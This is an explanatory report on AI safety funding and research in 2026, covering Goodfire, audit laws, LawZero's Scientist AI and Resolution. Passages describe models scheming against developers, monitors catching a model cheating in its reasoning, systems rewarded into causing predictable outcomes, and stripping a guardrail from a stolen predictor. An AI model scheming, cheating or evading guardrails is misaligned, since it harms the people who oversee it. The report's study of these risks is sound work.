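In the summer of 2026, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The two did not reach a deal, partly because Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers, as IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays. Anthropic already owned a small stake from a $1 million investment in 2025.

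Buying Goodfire might have helped OpenAI's alignment research, because Goodfire's staff would have had more chips and the ability to change how OpenAI trains its models. But Anthropic and Google would have had good reason to stop showing their unreleased models to a rival's subsidiary, and Goodfire's findings about OpenAI would have become another case of a developer assessing itself. Goodfire therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to stay independent. That may not be true of the next offer, and Goodfire's legal form would not oblige its directors to refuse it.

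A security firm would be a less troublesome buyer, since it would have no frontier model to defend and developers could keep working with it. Irregular is probably the most natural target, because its tests resemble what security firms already sell. But the new owner might keep only the products with many customers and drop work such as studies of whether the next frontier model will scheme against its developer.

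### Rules that could create other customers

Pledges and laws could make demand for outside checks more dependable. The embedded-evaluator pledges and the White House accord have increased that demand and already brought work to four organisations. But these commitments are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the findings could let the arrangement expire or offer less access next time.

Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. If the law required audits, developers could no longer avoid scrutiny by ending a contract, and evaluators would have some assurance of work the following year. A registry would not create demand by itself, but it could help customers and regulators find auditors. The state could also use it to impose standards, such as a ban on auditing a company in which the auditor owns shares.

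An audit requirement could also favor lenient auditors. A developer that has to buy an audit wants to pass it quickly and cheaply, and the public can't easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. If developers choose their own auditors, Apollo could lose business to a competitor that asks for less access and finds fewer problems. Regulators could prevent this by appointing the auditor, or by setting a minimum level of access and requiring publication of the results. The developer could still pay for the audit, as long as it couldn't dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome finding.

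## LawZero: a nonprofit alternative

Apollo Research became a company, but Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, chose to start a nonprofit. He launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors, as Waters (2025) reports in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*. Bengio doubted that commercial labs would keep to their missions, and noted that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, according to The Decoder.

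LawZero has no shareholders or customers to satisfy. It also wants to build a different kind of AI from the frontier labs, which are developing agents that make plans and carry them out. Bengio thinks the usual way of training these agents makes them dangerous.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio calls his alternative Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how they would train it. They trace the problems with current models to pretraining, which teaches a model to imitate people, perhaps including their drives, and to reinforcement learning, which rewards answers for their effect on whoever scores them.

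LawZero would first rewrite the training data to separate what people say from what is true. If a website claims a supplement cures colds, an ordinary language model learns to write similar text. Scientist AI would record only that the website made the claim, and treat whether it is true as an open question. Direct measurements and mathematical proofs could enter the data as facts.

A neural network called the Predictor would then learn to answer open questions with probabilities. It would aim for the Bayesian posterior, which combines a starting estimate with all the evidence. Suppose that the starting estimate for the supplement is 10 percent. The website would make its claim 90 percent of the time if the supplement worked and 60 percent of the time if it didn't, because it sells the product. The new estimate is

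(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14 percent

so the claim makes little difference. Measurements from a clinical trial that were 18 times as likely if the supplement worked would raise the estimate to 75 percent. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

Another component, the Explainer, would generate statements that might account for the evidence, such as "the website profits from sales". The Predictor would estimate how likely each statement was to be true and use it to improve the answer. People could read the statements to see what the answer was based on.

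The most important rule is that training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. If a system announces that a bank has a 90 percent chance of failing, customers may panic and make the forecast come true. A forecast of 5 percent might also prove accurate, because nobody panics. A system rewarded for how accurate its forecasts turn out to be could learn to cause whatever is easiest to predict. LawZero's Predictor would learn only from a fixed dataset. Separate code that people can inspect would choose between the two forecasts, for example by preferring the less harmful one.

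A business would find this rule hard to follow. Companies improve their products by watching how customers respond, and Bengio and colleagues forbid using those responses even to choose between versions of the Predictor. A lab without customers gives up much less by following the rule.

### Checking another system's actions

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. When the agent proposed an action, the Predictor would estimate the odds of a specified harm if the action went ahead and if it didn't. The guardrail would block the action if

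ln(odds if it goes ahead) − ln(odds if it does not) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that people set. With α = 1, it would block an action that raised the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, because the difference is 2.3.

Small risks can still add up. With α = 0.1, each permitted action could raise the odds by about 10 percent, so 100 actions whose effects accumulate could multiply the odds by as much as 22,000. Bengio and colleagues accept that a real system would also need to limit the total risk. Their method assumes that doing nothing is safe, so it would need changes to handle emergencies.

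At the launch, Bengio said that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. That may be too strict for now, because OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that a weaker model could read a stronger one's reasoning and catch it cheating. But if agents' reasoning becomes harder to follow, a monitor will need to be more capable. It could then use about as much computing power as the agent, whereas OpenAI's current monitoring uses about a fifth as much as the models it covers. Developers might not run such a monitor unless a law required it.

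### How likely training is to go wrong

Even with honest data and the right rules, training might happen to produce a Predictor that hides dangers. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on this risk:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The proof groups all the networks that random starting values could produce by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply a group's share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number directly, so the strength of the proof depends on the reasons for thinking that both are small.

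The main reason is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, Scientist AI guards a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for a disaster to happen. If one Predictor in 100 made any particular mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 mistakes would be 10^−20,000.

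The researchers offer this as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Still, a neural network's mistakes often occur together, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed. Scientist AI would learn differently, so those experiments don't refute the plan, but they are a good reason to distrust the tiny number. Researchers could test the claim by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would disprove the claim, but the test could not prove it.

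The Predictor might also hold beliefs that it can't express in words. The Explainer would not reveal these beliefs, a problem that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they have only partly solved.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

The main objection to Scientist AI is that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could list a thousand possible actions, ask the Predictor which was most likely to make money, carry out that action and repeat. The whole system would then pursue a goal even though the Predictor still had none. Bengio and colleagues agree that their guarantees do not cover misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor.

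Bengio proposes putting any planning and acting into code that people can inspect and the guardrail can block. This should make a system's goals much easier to check than if they were hidden in a network's weights. But the protection works only while the operator keeps the guardrail, and someone who stole the Predictor could run it without one. Bengio accepts that a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). He therefore also wants strong governance, and LawZero has recruited people with experience in human rights and democratic values to guide its decisions. They can restrain LawZero, but they have no control over a rival that copies its published method.

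Predictors might also fall behind agents, which can do more of the work that companies pay for. Bengio calls this a false choice in Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, because he thinks society can get AI's benefits without agents. His argument is more convincing for science, where a good prediction can help a researcher choose which drug to test, than for office work, where the customer wants the job done. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), also suggests using Scientist AI as a research tool to help build more capable systems safely.

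Bengio does not expect LawZero to catch up on its own. He told the Guardian that its purpose was to demonstrate the method and then convince donors, governments or AI labs to pay for training at frontier scale. He also wants frontier AI development to halt. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (November 2026), he urges AI researchers who care about humanity and democracy to reconsider their work. A halt would give LawZero time, but no frontier lab has agreed to one.

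### Public money and donated chips

Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero on 16 September 2026 (LawZero, 2026). Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). If a Canadian dollar is worth 72 US cents, the total is about US$216 million, which is seven times what LawZero had at its launch but about 2.7% of SSI's reported funding.

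LawZero will spend the money on researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin. Two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, will provide dedicated computing capacity in Canada. On 27 July, the day Nvidia announced its investment in SSI, LawZero announced that Nvidia had also donated computing resources for training and testing core parts of Scientist AI. LawZero has not said how many chips either arrangement provides, so outsiders can't tell how large a model it could train.

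LawZero had about 30 employees in 2026. Its job advertisement *Director, Evaluations* describes a planned evaluation team of 8 to 10 people, separate from its researchers, that would give Scientist AI and frontier language models the same tests. These tests could show whether Scientist AI was good enough for people to want to use it, but an internal team can't replace outside evaluators.

LawZero does not seem to have released a trained Scientist AI or any results comparing one with existing models, so there may not be much to test yet. The July 2026 paper lists what the data-rewriting stage must achieve but does not provide a finished method. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that his research had raised his optimism "by a big margin", but that was a founder's judgement of an untested system. LawZero is still more open than SSI, because anyone can check its proofs and assumptions.

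The governments' money would not pay for even one leading system at the $500 million cost assumed earlier for SSI. If its method works, LawZero may have to seek investors, as OpenAI did.

BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero says it is a nonprofit to avoid pressure from markets and governments. The Canadian and German governments now provide most of its known funding, and their ministers expect jobs and national computing capacity in return. Gowling WLG notes that Canada's 2026 budget also highlights an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a commercial AI company, which is more than ten times Canada's contribution to LawZero. There is no sign that either government has tried to steer the research, but LawZero might hesitate to criticise their plans for AI.

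### Sequent, now called Resolution

LawZero hopes that someone will eventually train its system at frontier scale. Resolution, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving announced in June 2026, does not plan to compete on capability. Irving was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, and his co-founders came from the institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They first called the nonprofit Sequent but renamed it two weeks later, after Irving discovered that a former colleague's startup already had that name.

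Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants good reasons to believe it will be safe. Its founders think most methods at the frontier labs are reactive, fixing observed failures without explaining when the fixes will stop working. Resolution will pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once. All of them could fail, but the founders hope that progress on one will fill gaps in another.

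One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge a question they couldn't answer alone. Mathematicians might prove that honesty is the best strategy in a debate. The proof would be useless if training never led the systems to that strategy, so Resolution also wants to study how networks learn. It plans to give much of this work to AI agents, partly because proofs help separate real progress from plausible mistakes. The founders are not confident that such automation will work in time.

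Resolution's $160 million comes entirely from Coefficient Giving, a large American donor that also supports LawZero. According to Resolution, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The money will pay for AI agents and small and medium-sized experiments, but "no large training runs".

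Joining a frontier lab would have given the founders better access to models. They stayed outside so they could warn people loudly if they found that alignment is extremely hard. They also thought urgent work on current models would pull them away from longer-term research, much as Leike had described at OpenAI. But they expect some developers to withhold their newest models from groups without strong security, and perhaps from all outsiders. They made the organisation large partly to share the cost of that security between projects.

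### What nonprofits gain and lose

Nonprofits can now raise as much as some specialised startups, but far less than the companies that train frontier models or hope to:

| Organisation | Form | Reported funding | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Nonprofit | Up to C$300 million, plus nearly $30 million at launch | Two governments and donors |
| Resolution | Nonprofit | $160 million, partly conditional | One donor |
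| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | $209 million | Investors, with some income from clients |
| SSI | Company | About $8 billion | Investors |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | $141 billion before its listing | Investors and customers |

Nonprofits have less money but more freedom in what they study and say. Resolution can spend years on a proof that no customer would buy, and neither group would lose sales by announcing that its method had failed. But donors and governments can still lose interest, and Resolution would be in trouble if its only funder did. Unlike investors, who might keep paying in the hope of a return, donors have no financial reason to continue.

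Nonprofits are also at a disadvantage in hiring because they have no shares to offer. A LawZero job advertisement lists health insurance, at least 20 days of holiday and a pension contribution of at least 4 percent. Resolution promises salaries well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay but says it won't match the equity at frontier labs. At the price of Anthropic's November share sale, 0.01 percent of the company was worth about $150 million, almost as much as Resolution's whole grant.

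Some people will accept the difference. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, had already given up a tenured university post to work on alignment. But Resolution says experienced researchers are scarce, and concedes that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse for other groups.

Some of the wealth created by frontier labs may go to nonprofits as donations. Resolution expects large sums from the OpenAI Foundation and from people enriched by Anthropic's listing. LawZero's backers already include Nvidia and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but its donors may own shares in AI companies, and the halt that Bengio wants could make those shares worth much less.
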